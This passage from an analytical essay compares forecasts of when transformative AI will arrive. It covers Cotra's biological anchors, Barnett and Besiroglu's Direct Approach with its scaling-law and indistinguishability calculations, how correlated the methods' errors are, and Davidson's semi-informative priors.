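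Yudkowsky also objects to Cotra's treatment of new ideas as a steady reduction in the computation needed for training. By his estimate, her rate implies that AI methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, 2006 methods should have been able to match the systems of 2021 using 50 times as much computation, which he considers plainly false. He expects the developers of human-level AI to use a different approach, not a more efficient version of the one Cotra imagines.

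In the discussion that followed, Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm improves over a range of computation, beyond which more computation helps little. On this view, new algorithms matter mainly because they allow performance to keep rising with computation. Researchers find them once the hardware is good enough to try them, so overall progress can still follow computation closely. Vanessa Kosoy, who had raised the same objection as Yudkowsky, found it suspicious that the relationship would stay smooth across very different algorithms. But if it does, she wrote, the brain provides an upper limit on the computation needed, because researchers would match the brain once they had as much computation as it uses, or sooner if its methods are inefficient. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the report in similar terms.

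Xu's view preserves the trend but makes the 2020 requirement harder to interpret. If 2020 algorithms stop benefiting from more computation well before 10^34 FLOP, no amount of computation would train a transformative model with them, and the figure is meaningful only when combined with an assumed rate of progress. An error in that rate then affects the requirement as well as the date.

Yudkowsky ends his essay by predicting that Cotra's date is too late. He thinks the right comparison for training lies somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which a capable learner gets as much as it can from its experience. He expects new approaches to move AI from the first toward the second and so reduce the computation needed. He is somewhat embarrassed to offer this argument, since it too relies on biology. He also suspects that Cotra's median follows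 an old pattern, noted by the writer Charles Platt, in which forecasters put human-level AI about 30 years away whenever they write. Matthew Barnett tested the pattern on past forecasts and found a poor fit. The fit improved after he dropped every prediction later than 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years ahead. Cotra's was 32, so the test is weak evidence against her.

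As of 2026, Alexander judges that Yudkowsky was right about the direction but, so far, wrong about the cause. Most forecasters now expect human-level AI well before 2050, but developers are getting there by scaling up deep learning, not through a new approach of the kind Yudkowsky described. Alexander considers the one notable change, models that use more computation to think before they answer, too small to count as such an approach. The scaling laws have mostly held, which supports the part of Cotra's method that comes from machine learning but does not settle whether she was right to apply them to the brain.

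"Bottom-up" therefore accurately describes the starting totals of the lifetime and evolution anchors, which together have 15% of the weight. For the other four anchors, Cotra extrapolates from neural networks to a model whose size she takes from biology. Someone who thinks the brain is a poor guide could keep the rest of that calculation but would need another way to decide how good a model has to be.

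## The Direct Approach and its human reference points

The Direct Approach uses human writing instead of the brain as its standard for a transformative model. If experts cannot tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model can presumably do the thinking that goes into such papers. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) use a scaling law to estimate how much computation training such a model would take.

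Cotra had considered extrapolating the performance of AI systems directly, but thought it was too unclear what to measure. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the blog post that introduced the Direct Approach, Matthew Barnett proposes measuring a language model's loss. He had tried something similar in 2021, when he extended the trend in loss to the lowest possible value, which he identified with human-level performance. By the Chinchilla scaling law, a model would need infinite computation to reach that value, so in the newer method he asks how close to it is close enough. Barnett thought the new method would most likely be useless for forecasting, though he considered the existing forecasting models probably worse.

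### From loss to a judge's evidence

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually come next, in units called nats. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the loss of their models:

loss = E + A / P^a + B / D^b

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the lowest achievable loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the "entropy of natural text". Even a perfect predictor could not get below it, because writers do not always choose the same next word. The other two terms, one for model size and one for data, make up the reducible loss.

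A model's loss on human text is the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If E is the entropy of human text, the reducible loss equals this divergence.

The divergence determines how quickly a judge can tell a model's text from a person's. Barnett and Besiroglu imagine an ideal judge who knows how likely human writers and the model each are to produce any given token. The judge starts with even odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the two probabilities after each token. If a person wrote the text, the logarithm of the odds moves toward "human" by an average of d nats per token, where d is the divergence. The judge stops on reaching a chosen confidence c in either answer. Using a result that Abraham Wald published in 1945, Barnett and Besiroglu estimate how many tokens this takes. When the judge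 requires the same confidence for both answers, their estimate comes to

tokens = (2c − 1) × ln(c / (1 − c)) / d

Halving the reducible loss therefore doubles the amount of text the judge needs. Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the amount that a particular judge needs. In their example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to tell a chess program from another grandmaster. Most games are shorter than that, so the program probably plays at about grandmaster level.

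The derivation assumes that language is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't change over time and that one long enough sample represents the whole. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language is neither. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Nuño Sempere (2023) accepts the assumption as a reasonable approximation but wonders whether it holds for texts containing new scientific discoveries.

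Sempere also questions the assumption that the judge's confidence ends up close to the threshold. A model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a mistake that reveals it is a model, as some image generators do when they draw hands. The loss is a poor guide to such mistakes because it measures how well the model predicts human text. When the model writes the text, the judge's progress depends on the divergence in the other direction, which the scaling law does not give. Putting a tiny probability on something no person would write barely raises the model's training loss, but an ideal judge would recognize the model as soon as it wrote that.

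### A worked example

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10^12 parameters would be trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The parameter term is 406.4 / (10^12)^0.34, or 0.034 nats, and the data term is 410.7 / (2 × 10^13)^0.28, or 0.077 nats. The reducible loss is the sum of these terms, about 0.11 nats per token.

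Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or 3.0 nats of evidence. At 0.11 nats per token, an ideal judge accumulates this in about 27 tokens, or about 20 words. The formula above gives 24 tokens because it allows for cases where the judge stops at the wrong answer. At the 90% confidence Barnett and Besiroglu use for their chart, the formula gives 16 tokens.

These numbers depend somewhat on the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values of the exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in the source file of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. Using these values lowers the reducible loss to 0.10 nats and raises the number of tokens from 27 to 30. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on C4, another collection of web text, with both exponents equal to 0.353. That fit gives 0.06 nats and 49 tokens.

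### How compute grows with task length

For a given amount of computation C, the best split between parameters and data makes the reducible loss proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)). With the rounded constants, it is

d = 814 × (C / 6)^(−0.154)

The amount of text a judge needs is inversely proportional to d, so it grows as C^0.154. The computation needed therefore grows as the length of the text to the power 6.5, so making a model's text hard to recognize over ten times the length takes about three million times as much computation.

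People are worse judges than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human needs more tokens by a constant factor, called the slowdown. The table shows the training compute, in FLOP, at which a judge would need the given number of tokens to reach 90% confidence.

| Task length in tokens | Ideal judge | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 50 | Slowdown of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^37 | 10^31 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^22 |
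| 5,600 | 4 × 10^42 | 10^36 | 3 × 10^31 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 21,000 | 2 × 10^46 | 6 × 10^39 | 2 × 10^35 | 5 × 10^30 |
| 100,000 | 5 × 10^50 | 2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^39 | 10^35 |

The second row is Epoch AI's figure for a typical scientific paper, and the third is close to the median task length that Barnett and Besiroglu assume.

In his blog post, Barnett suggests choosing a slowdown by asking how long a text Chinchilla can write coherently. An ideal judge needs about 7 tokens to recognize Chinchilla, according to the formula. A slowdown of 10 makes that about 70 tokens, roughly a tweet, and a slowdown of 50 makes it about 360, roughly a short blog post. Someone who thinks Chinchilla can write coherent tweets but not short blog posts should choose a slowdown between 10 and 50. Reasoning this way, Barnett put the requirement for a transformative model at 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and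 considered 10^40 a reasonable hard upper bound.

### The published distribution

For their own estimate, Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from members of Epoch's team. The resulting distribution for the task length has a median of about 21,000 tokens, with 15th and 85th percentiles of 3,129 and 141,714. The distribution for the slowdown has a median of about 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of 9.85 and 289. Together, the two medians give a requirement of about 10^35 FLOP.

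The spread is wide because the calculation raises both guesses to the power 6.5. If the two are independent and the scaling law is exact, the middle 70% of the distribution runs from about 10^28 to 10^42 FLOP. The middle 80% covers about 18 orders of magnitude. Barnett criticizes Cotra's distribution as uninformative because it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, but his own is only slightly narrower before adjustments.

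Epoch AI's interactive model adjusts the distribution in two ways. It lowers the probability of requirements near or below 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training runs in 2023, because none of those runs had produced a transformative model. It also multiplies each requirement's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, because Epoch AI thinks the method gives an upper bound that is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high. By itself, this second adjustment reduces 10^35 FLOP to about 10^32. Epoch AI does not derive the fraction 5/7 from any measurement.

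Combined with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The median year is 2029, and the 90th percentile is 2084. Epoch AI warns that these are not its researchers' overall views. It last revised the model's inputs in October 2023, when it changed the growth rates for investment and algorithms.

### Human text, human judges and the length of a task

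The scaling law describes how loss falls as computation increases, but not what level of loss would be transformative. The Direct Approach derives that level from three human reference points.

The model learns to imitate human text. The floor E measures how unpredictable that text is, and how fast a model approaches the floor also depends partly on the text. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the exponent for data from statistics of the text alone. The need for human text also limits what a developer can train on. At 10^35 FLOP, the formula calls for about 4 × 10^15 parameters and 5 × 10^18 tokens, some 300,000 times as much text as Meta used for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Text generated by other models could add to the supply, but it would have to match human writing closely, or the model would learn to imitate something else.

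The slowdown describes human judges and has a large effect on the compute requirement. For a task of 21,000 tokens, replacing the ideal judge with a typical human lowers the requirement from 10^46 to 10^35 FLOP. A judge twice as observant as the typical one would raise that second figure about 90-fold. Epoch AI calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective of its parameters and had no reliable data on it.

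Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure how much slower human judges are than an ideal judge. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop once they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Comparing their results with the ideal judge's would show how large the slowdown is and whether it varies between kinds of text. Sempere doubts that a constant factor is the right model, because judges who knew their own slowdown could correct for it. He suggests that people also sometimes take evidence for one answer as evidence for the other.

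A slowdown of 53 means that people use about 2% of the available evidence. At the central estimate, a 21,000-token text contains about 93 nats of evidence, enough for an ideal judge to reach odds of about 10^40 to one. The method therefore assumes that the differences experts miss do not matter to the work. This is plausible for a slight preference for certain adjectives, but less so for a subtle mistake in a proof, which ruins the result even if most readers overlook it.

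The third reference point is the length of the task. Epoch AI starts with the length of a scientific paper, because it thinks a model that could write papers as good as scientists' would probably be transformative. An average paper in 2014 had 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens, and the median answer in the poll of Epoch's staff was almost four times as long. A book or a research program would be a longer task, and a single argument within a paper would be a shorter one.

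Barnett calls this length the k-horizon. Like Cotra's H, it reflects a judgement about how long a stretch of work matters. At the reading speed Cotra assumes, 21,000 tokens take about 75 minutes, which would fall in her medium band. But the k-horizon measures how much finished output a judge examines, not how long feedback takes during training, as H does.

H and the task length also enter the calculations differently. H multiplies the training requirement, so a tenfold error in H causes a tenfold error in the compute estimate. The task length sets a target for the loss, so a tenfold error in it changes the compute estimate by 6.5 orders of magnitude. Cotra's full range for H, from one second to 32 years, changes her requirement by nine orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's 80% range for task length, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, changes the Direct Approach's requirement by about 13.

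A document's length is also a doubtful measure of the work behind it. A scientist may spend months on experiments and failed ideas before writing a paper that takes 20 minutes to read. A commenter on Barnett's post objected that important papers go beyond everything written before, so a model might pass the test by coherently restating what is already known. Barnett replied that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and that existing models could already produce novel work such as poetry. But poems don't have to agree with experiments, so they are weak evidence that a model trained on papers would learn to make discoveries.

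### Problems with extrapolating the formula

A training run of 10^35 FLOP would be 11 orders of magnitude larger than Chinchilla's. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the scaling law's form and constants are uncertain, and that it applies only to the kind of model and data used in the original experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the relationship between loss and computation curved on a logarithmic scale, so small and large models led to different predictions, but they left this curvature out of their analysis.

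Small changes in the exponents have large effects when the scaling law is extrapolated this far. Epoch AI gives each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05. Lowering the data exponent by that much, from 0.28 to 0.23, raises the central requirement from 10^35 to 10^39 FLOP if the other constants stay the same. Using the C4 fit instead lowers the requirement from 10^35 to 3 × 10^32 FLOP.

Later work confirmed that the fit is less certain than it first appeared. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a published chart and recalculated the exponent that describes how the best model size grows with computation. The exponent's central value remained about 0.5, but its confidence interval was over 40 times wider than the reported one, as Besiroglu and colleagues had argued.

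Two other papers tested the Chinchilla formula's predictions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicted the loss of larger runs poorly, with errors that grew as the gap in computation widened. *Skaling* (2026) compared it with a newer formula on another set of training runs. When both formulas were fitted to the full set, their errors on the farthest predictions were similar. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues designed the formula to choose a model's size and amount of data, which requires much less accuracy than predicting loss to within a few thousandths of a nat.

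The Direct Approach needs that accuracy because, at its central estimate, the reducible loss is 0.0044 nats per token, about 0.25% of the floor. The method assumes that the floor is the entropy of human text, though it does not use the floor's value directly. The commenter on Barnett's post argued that the floor is only the lowest loss a particular architecture and training method can reach. Barnett replied that the floor should equal that entropy for a flexible enough model with enough data, but agreed that existing models would probably fall short, partly because they can only take in a limited amount of text at once.

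If the fitted floor is even 0.01 nats above the true entropy, an error of about 0.6%, the divergence never drops below 0.01. A typical human judge can then recognize the model within about 9,300 tokens, however much computation goes into training. The model could pass for a human author over the length of an average paper, but not over the median task length.

The law also comes from internet text, while the task is scientific writing. The Kempner Institute's *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* found that losses on different datasets follow predictable relationships, so a researcher could estimate a law for scientific text without repeating every experiment. Its predictions extended to models with 20 times the computation of the largest model in the fit, but that is far less than 11 orders of magnitude.

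### Loss and capability

The first weakness Barnett lists is his interpretation of loss. He thought it unclear how much a model's loss reveals about its abilities, and thought forecasters might eventually need results from tests of particular skills. Sarma and colleagues similarly describe the relationship between loss and general intelligence as unclear.

Recent attempts to predict test scores partly support this concern. In December 2025, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple found that a simple power law relates training compute to accuracy on several popular tests when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. Predicting accuracy directly worked better than predicting the loss and then converting it to a score, because errors in the two steps compounded. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted scores on 66 tasks from a model's losses on individual tokens. The average error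 was 2.04%, 38% lower than with the usual method based on average loss.

Performance is fairly predictable, but average loss leaves out useful information about it. A wrong sign in an equation and an unusual adjective can add the same amount to the loss, though only the wrong sign spoils the work. Barnett and Besiroglu's argument does not depend on loss tracking test scores at every level, because it concerns a model whose output experts cannot distinguish from human work over a whole task. If the experts are good enough to notice every mistake that matters, such a model must make few of them. The objection is stronger against the slowdown, which allows many differences from human work to remain without separating the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

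### Indistinguishability as an upper bound

A model can be competent without resembling a person. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a Go program that may play very well and still be easy to tell from a human player. They present their result as an upper bound on the training needed, since another kind of model might do the job with less. Sempere, who described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, thought they should have stated this more prominently.

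The bound could be very loose. The formula implies that a typical human judge would recognize the model in the worked example after about 840 tokens, far less than the length of a paper. METR's tests show that current models can complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. METR tested different models from the one in the example and didn't measure whether their work looks human, but the comparison still suggests that a model can do useful work on much longer tasks than it could imitate without detection.

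Much of that usefulness may come from reinforcement learning after pretraining, but the Direct Approach covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can make a model better at a task while making its writing less like a person's. Epoch AI replies to such objections that developers may well find a more efficient method than imitation, and partly for this reason it moves the distribution toward lower requirements. This preserves the upper bound but doesn't show how to calculate how much computation the more efficient method would need. To estimate the actual requirement, one would also have to count the computation used in reinforcement learning, and would need a scaling law for that stage.

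Only the version with an ideal judge guarantees that no test of the text could distinguish the model from a person, and that version requires 10^46 FLOP for the median task length. The lower figure of 10^35 FLOP is an upper bound only if human judges notice everything important, the scaling law holds, and human text contains what the model needs to learn.

### Whether the method is purely top-down

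Sarma and colleagues are right about the Direct Approach in the sense that its compute requirement uses no estimate of the brain, the genome or evolution, so it would stay the same even if a synapse did a thousand times more computation than Carlsmith thought. The requirement does depend on a guess by Epoch's staff about how much text trained readers need, and it would fall by 6.5 orders of magnitude if they needed ten times as much.

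The method is therefore top-down in how it extrapolates loss, but people still provide the standard for success. Human writing and judgement are products of biology, but the Direct Approach measures them as behavior, without estimating the computation behind them. These human inputs do the most to determine where the extrapolation stops, so the method is not purely an extrapolation of machine-learning trends.

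## Whether the two methods err independently

If Cotra's report and the Direct Approach agree about the compute requirement, the value of that agreement as evidence depends on how correlated their errors are.

A method's error is its estimate minus the true compute requirement, with both measured in orders of magnitude. The two methods' errors are independent if someone who knew the true requirement could learn nothing about one error from the other. For example, if Cotra's central estimate turned out to be three orders of magnitude too high, independent errors would mean there was no reason to expect the Direct Approach's estimate to be too high as well. The estimates themselves should still be correlated, because any two good estimates will be close to the true requirement.

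Using different methods does not guarantee independent errors. One surveyor could measure a mountain's height above a village with a barometer and another by trigonometry. If both take the village's height from the same faulty map, both will get the mountain's height above sea level wrong by the same amount.

Forecasts by different people can still share an error. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, takes its compute requirement from Cotra's report, so it shares any error in that figure. Epoch AI also published the Direct Approach, which calculates its compute requirement without Cotra's figures.

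### What the two estimates share

The two methods use different scaling laws, though both laws come from language models trained mostly on internet text. Cotra's exponent is close to Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 results, while the Direct Approach uses Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula. Some known errors therefore affect only one method, such as the learning-rate problem in the 2020 experiments and the mistakes that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the 2022 fit. But both methods assume that power laws from existing models still hold for models many orders of magnitude larger.

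Updating Cotra's data law with the 2022 results links the two methods more closely, because both calculations then depend on the same two fitted exponents, a for parameters and b for data. Cotra's α corresponds to the ratio a/b, while the Direct Approach uses ab/(a + b), which determines how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows.

The table shows how the two requirements change when each exponent falls by 0.05, Epoch AI's standard deviation for it. For Cotra's formula, the data requirement stays fixed at GPT-3's size. For the Direct Approach, the other constants keep their published values, and the task length and slowdown stay at their medians.

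| Change in the exponent | Cotra's requirement | Direct Approach's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| b falls from 0.28 to 0.23 | Rises by 0.9 orders of magnitude | Rises by 4.1 orders of magnitude |
| a falls from 0.34 to 0.29 | Falls by 0.6 orders of magnitude | Rises by 2.7 orders of magnitude |

An error in *b* moves both estimates in the same direction, but an error in *a* moves them in opposite directions. Sharing a parameter therefore doesn't always make two estimates wrong in the same direction.

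Both methods also use human performance as the target. If a model could transform the economy while remaining much worse than people at many tasks, both methods would overestimate the requirement. Both make some allowance for this, but the size of each allowance is a judgement, so both allowances could be too small.

Cotra and Epoch AI also both lower the probability they assign to requirements close to the largest training runs of their time. If a training run of that size could have worked with a better choice of data or tasks, both adjustments are mistaken for the same reason.

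The most important premise the two methods share is that current training methods would produce a transformative model if developers used enough computation. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) explicitly assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had two to five years to experiment and design the training run. Better algorithms only reduce that amount. The Direct Approach makes a similar assumption about training a model to predict text.

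An error in a shared parameter such as b shifts both estimates by some number of orders of magnitude. If the shared premise is false, R does not exist, because no amount of computation would make those methods work. Neither estimate would then indicate when transformative AI will arrive. It could come sooner than both forecasts imply if researchers found a better approach, as Yudkowsky expected, or much later if they didn't.

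### A model of shared error

A simple model divides each method's error into a shared part S and a part of its own, U:

Cotra's error = S + U₁

Direct Approach's error = S + U₂

S, U₁ and U₂ are independent of one another. If both errors have the same total spread, the correlation between them is the shared fraction of the variance:

correlation = (spread of S)² / (total spread)²

Here "spread" means the standard deviation in orders of magnitude. The table uses a total spread of 3 for each method. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from either forecast.

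| Shared spread | Each method's own spread | Correlation | Expected error of one method if the other is 3 too high | Spread of the gap between the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.44 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

A shared spread of 1 is a third of the total spread but accounts for only a ninth of the variance, so the correlation is low. Doubling the shared spread makes the correlation four times as high if the total stays the same.

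The last column shows why comparing the two estimates reveals little about their correlation. S cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so the gap depends only on the methods' own errors. Cotra's distribution has a median of about 10^36 FLOP, according to Davidson. The Direct Approach's central estimate is 10^35 FLOP before Epoch AI's adjustments and about 10^32 after the adjustment that shifts the whole distribution. A gap of one or four orders of magnitude would be unsurprising in any row of the table. Measuring the correlation would require many cases where both methods made a forecast and the true answer later became known. No such cases exist for transformative AI, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

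#### The case for a low correlation

Most of the uncertainty in each method comes from inputs the other doesn't use. For Cotra these are mainly the brain estimate and H, and for the Direct Approach they are the task length and the slowdown.

The effects of changing a and b give a rough idea of the correlation that shared exponents would cause. If the errors in a and b are independent, the covariance is the sum of each exponent's effect on one method times its effect on the other. The product for b is 0.9 × 4.1, or about 3.7, and the product for a is −0.6 × 2.7, or about −1.6, so the covariance is about 2.1.

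The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two methods' total spreads. With Cotra's weights, the medians of her six anchors alone have a spread of about 3.5. The middle 80% of the Direct Approach's distribution covers 18 orders of magnitude before adjustments, which corresponds to a spread of about 7. This gives a correlation of about 2.1 / (3.5 × 7), or 0.09. Including the uncertainty within each of Cotra's anchors would lower the correlation.

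The correlation is low largely because both methods are imprecise. Better measurements would raise it if they reduced only the methods' own errors. Suppose neuroscientists narrowed the range for the brain, and other researchers measured H by experiment and the slowdown by testing human judges. If each method's own spread fell to 1 while the shared spread stayed at 1, the correlation would be 0.5, and uncertainty about scaling would account for half of the variance in each estimate.

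#### The case for failure together

The calculation above covers only errors in the exponents. It leaves out the possibility that the shared premise is false, which can't be expressed in orders of magnitude.

Cotra's forecast makes some room for this possibility by leaving 10% of its probability outside her six anchors. A shorter post with the same title as Davidson's report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, notes that the distribution leaves some probability for "no amount would be enough". That probability is a judgement and doesn't depend on the anchor calculations. The Direct Approach's forecast leaves only 10% for all dates after 2084, whatever the reason for the delay.

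Both methods assume that current machine-learning techniques could eventually produce a transformative model. If that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, there is a 20% chance that both methods fail. If they rested on separate assumptions, each with an independent 20% chance of being false, the chance of both failing would be only 4%.

Agreement between the methods doesn't reduce that 20%. Both methods would give the same answers whether or not the premise is true, because none of their inputs tests it. Evidence about the premise comes from what happens as developers train larger models, particularly whether those models acquire abilities that current ones lack.

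If the premise is true, the two methods' errors are probably close to independent, apart from any shared mistake about the target or about low requirements. Their agreement is then modest evidence about the size of the requirement, but not evidence that a requirement exists.

### Forecasts that reuse Cotra's requirement

Several later forecasts use Cotra's distribution as an input, so there are fewer separate estimates of the requirement than there are published models.

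Davidson's 2023 model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, and when it would reach the later milestone. Davidson's median is 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model, "despite using the same distribution over AGI training requirements" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks). He expects developers to spend more on the largest training runs, includes the effect of AI speeding up research, and allows that running AI systems with enormous amounts of computation could bring full automation sooner. The ten-year difference therefore comes from these assumptions and provides no new evidence about the training requirement.

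Cotra's figures also affect Davidson's main estimate, which is that automating all cognitive tasks takes about four orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 20% of them, with a range of one to eight. He doubts that 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would be enough for the 20%, so if full automation requires 10^36, the gap must be less than nine orders of magnitude. He also uses Cotra's idea of horizon length, and expects a gap of more than five orders of magnitude if short-horizon training is enough for 20% of tasks but the rest need long-horizon training.

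Davidson also adopted Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress. He noted that most measurements in particular fields showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed her in assuming two and a half years for training human-level AI. This assumption contributed to the largest error that Astral Codex Ten found in both forecasts. Because Davidson took his rate from Cotra, the similar rates in the two models are not independent evidence that the assumption was right.

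*GATE*, the economic model from Epoch AI, takes its default requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP and its range of 10^33 to 10^41 from Cotra's distribution. The range excludes the medians of her lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which she gives a combined weight of one quarter. The default also affects when partial automation begins, because *GATE* sets that point as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run of 2025 and full automation.

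*GATE* may also have adopted the figure without adjusting it for algorithmic progress. Cotra's requirement is for the algorithms of 2020, while *GATE* measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of 2025. The explanation of the default in *GATE*'s appendix mentions no adjustment for the five years in between. This adjustment would lower the requirement by about 0.6 orders of magnitude at Cotra's rate of progress, or by 2.4, to about 10^34, at Epoch AI's rate of a factor of three a year.

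Another of *GATE*'s inputs is the limit on how far better algorithms can reduce the need for computation. One of the appendix's three arguments about this limit compares Cotra's figure of 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime with Davidson's median of 10^36 for training human-level AI, a difference of 12 orders of magnitude. Both numbers originally come from Cotra's report, although the comparison cites two authors.

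The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a partial exception. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, and 89 experts on topics related to existential risk. Rose Hadshar and the institute later ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' median predictions in place of her figures for hardware prices, spending on the largest training run and algorithmic progress. They kept her figures for the compute requirement because the tournament had no question about it.

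With the new inputs, the model gives a 35% probability that the training run will be affordable by 2070 and 60% by 2100. With Cotra's own inputs, it gives about 46% by 2050. The comparison therefore tests her affordability inputs, which make a large difference to the result.

The tournament result differs from the superforecasters' own forecast of transformative AI. Their median probability of economic growth above 15% by 2100 was 2.75%, and that is a lower threshold than the growth of about 32% a year implied by Cotra's definition of a transformative model. Part of the difference arises because a training run can be affordable without anyone carrying it out. But the gap between 60% and 2.75% is so wide that the superforecasters probably rejected some other part of the framework, possibly including the requirement.

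One of the replaced inputs was still not fully independent of Cotra's. The tournament question on algorithmic progress was about the same AlexNet test that Cotra had used as her main source. A forecaster could have predicted the result perfectly and still given the model a rate of progress too slow for frontier AI.

These models are still useful for the questions they were built to answer, such as how quickly automation would affect the economy, but their requirements don't count as additional estimates. If Cotra's requirement is two orders of magnitude too high, Davidson's is too, and *GATE*'s default is at least that far off if it also needs the adjustment for 2025 algorithms.

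Expert surveys and prediction markets, which Sarma and colleagues count among the independent approaches, don't copy the requirement in this way. But survey respondents and market traders can read Cotra's report, and they see the same new AI systems. If all the forecasts shifted to earlier dates because forecasters saw the same systems improve, those shifts reflect one body of evidence.

### A forecast with fewer shared inputs

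More independent evidence would have to rely on neither the brain nor scaling laws. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, comes close by ignoring nearly everything about how AI works. He asks what someone should expect if they knew only how long researchers had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. In this earlier report, AGI means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

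He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the probability of an event that has never happened. After n failures in a row, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year since 1956 counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, and the chance of success by 2036 was about 20%. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes, a 91% chance within ten years.

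Davidson therefore chooses a lower probability for the first year. He considers how long people took to develop other ambitious technologies, how often inventions have transformed work and society, and how long mathematicians took to settle famous conjectures. His central value is 1/300. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success after n failures is then 1/(300 + n), or 1/364 for 2021. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is

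363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

or about 96%, which leaves a 4% chance of success. With a first-year probability of 1/1,000 the result is 1.5%, and with 1/100 it is 9%.

A version that measures effort in years of research work instead of calendar years gives 8%, because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly. Neither version uses a brain estimate or a scaling law. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, as Cotra did, and thanks her for comments on his report, but these two versions take no figures from hers. *GATE*, by contrast, has different authors but uses the same requirement as Cotra's report.

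A third version, which counts increases in the largest training run as attempts, depends partly on Cotra's report. To set its probabilities, Davidson uses Carlsmith's brain estimate to calculate the computation of a human lifetime, 10^24 FLOP, and takes Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP for evolution. He admits that this "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report", but includes it because its results are similar to those of his other methods. This version gives 15% by 2036. His overall estimate of 8% includes it, so only the separate estimates from the calendar and researcher versions do not use the biological figures.

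Those two versions give probabilities for dates, not directly for compute requirements. Converting a date into an amount of computation requires a forecast of how much developers will be able to afford by then, and the assumption that computation is what they lack, which reintroduces the shared premise. A 4% chance of AGI by 2036 is compatible with a requirement of 10^30 FLOP if researchers are missing an idea, or with 10^40 FLOP if they only need more hardware.

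Dates are a better basis for comparison, although the forecasts define their targets differently. The first row of the table gives Davidson's combined estimate, as Epoch AI reports it.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Cotra | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Direct Approach | 57% | 85% | Over 90% |

Davidson intended his result as a starting point for people to revise with more specific evidence, so the large differences after 2030 don't refute the other two forecasts. They do show how strong that evidence has to be. Raising a probability from 11% to 47% requires evidence about seven times as likely to appear if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. For someone who starts with Davidson's estimate and ends with Cotra's, nearly all of that factor has to come from the case for scaling up current methods.

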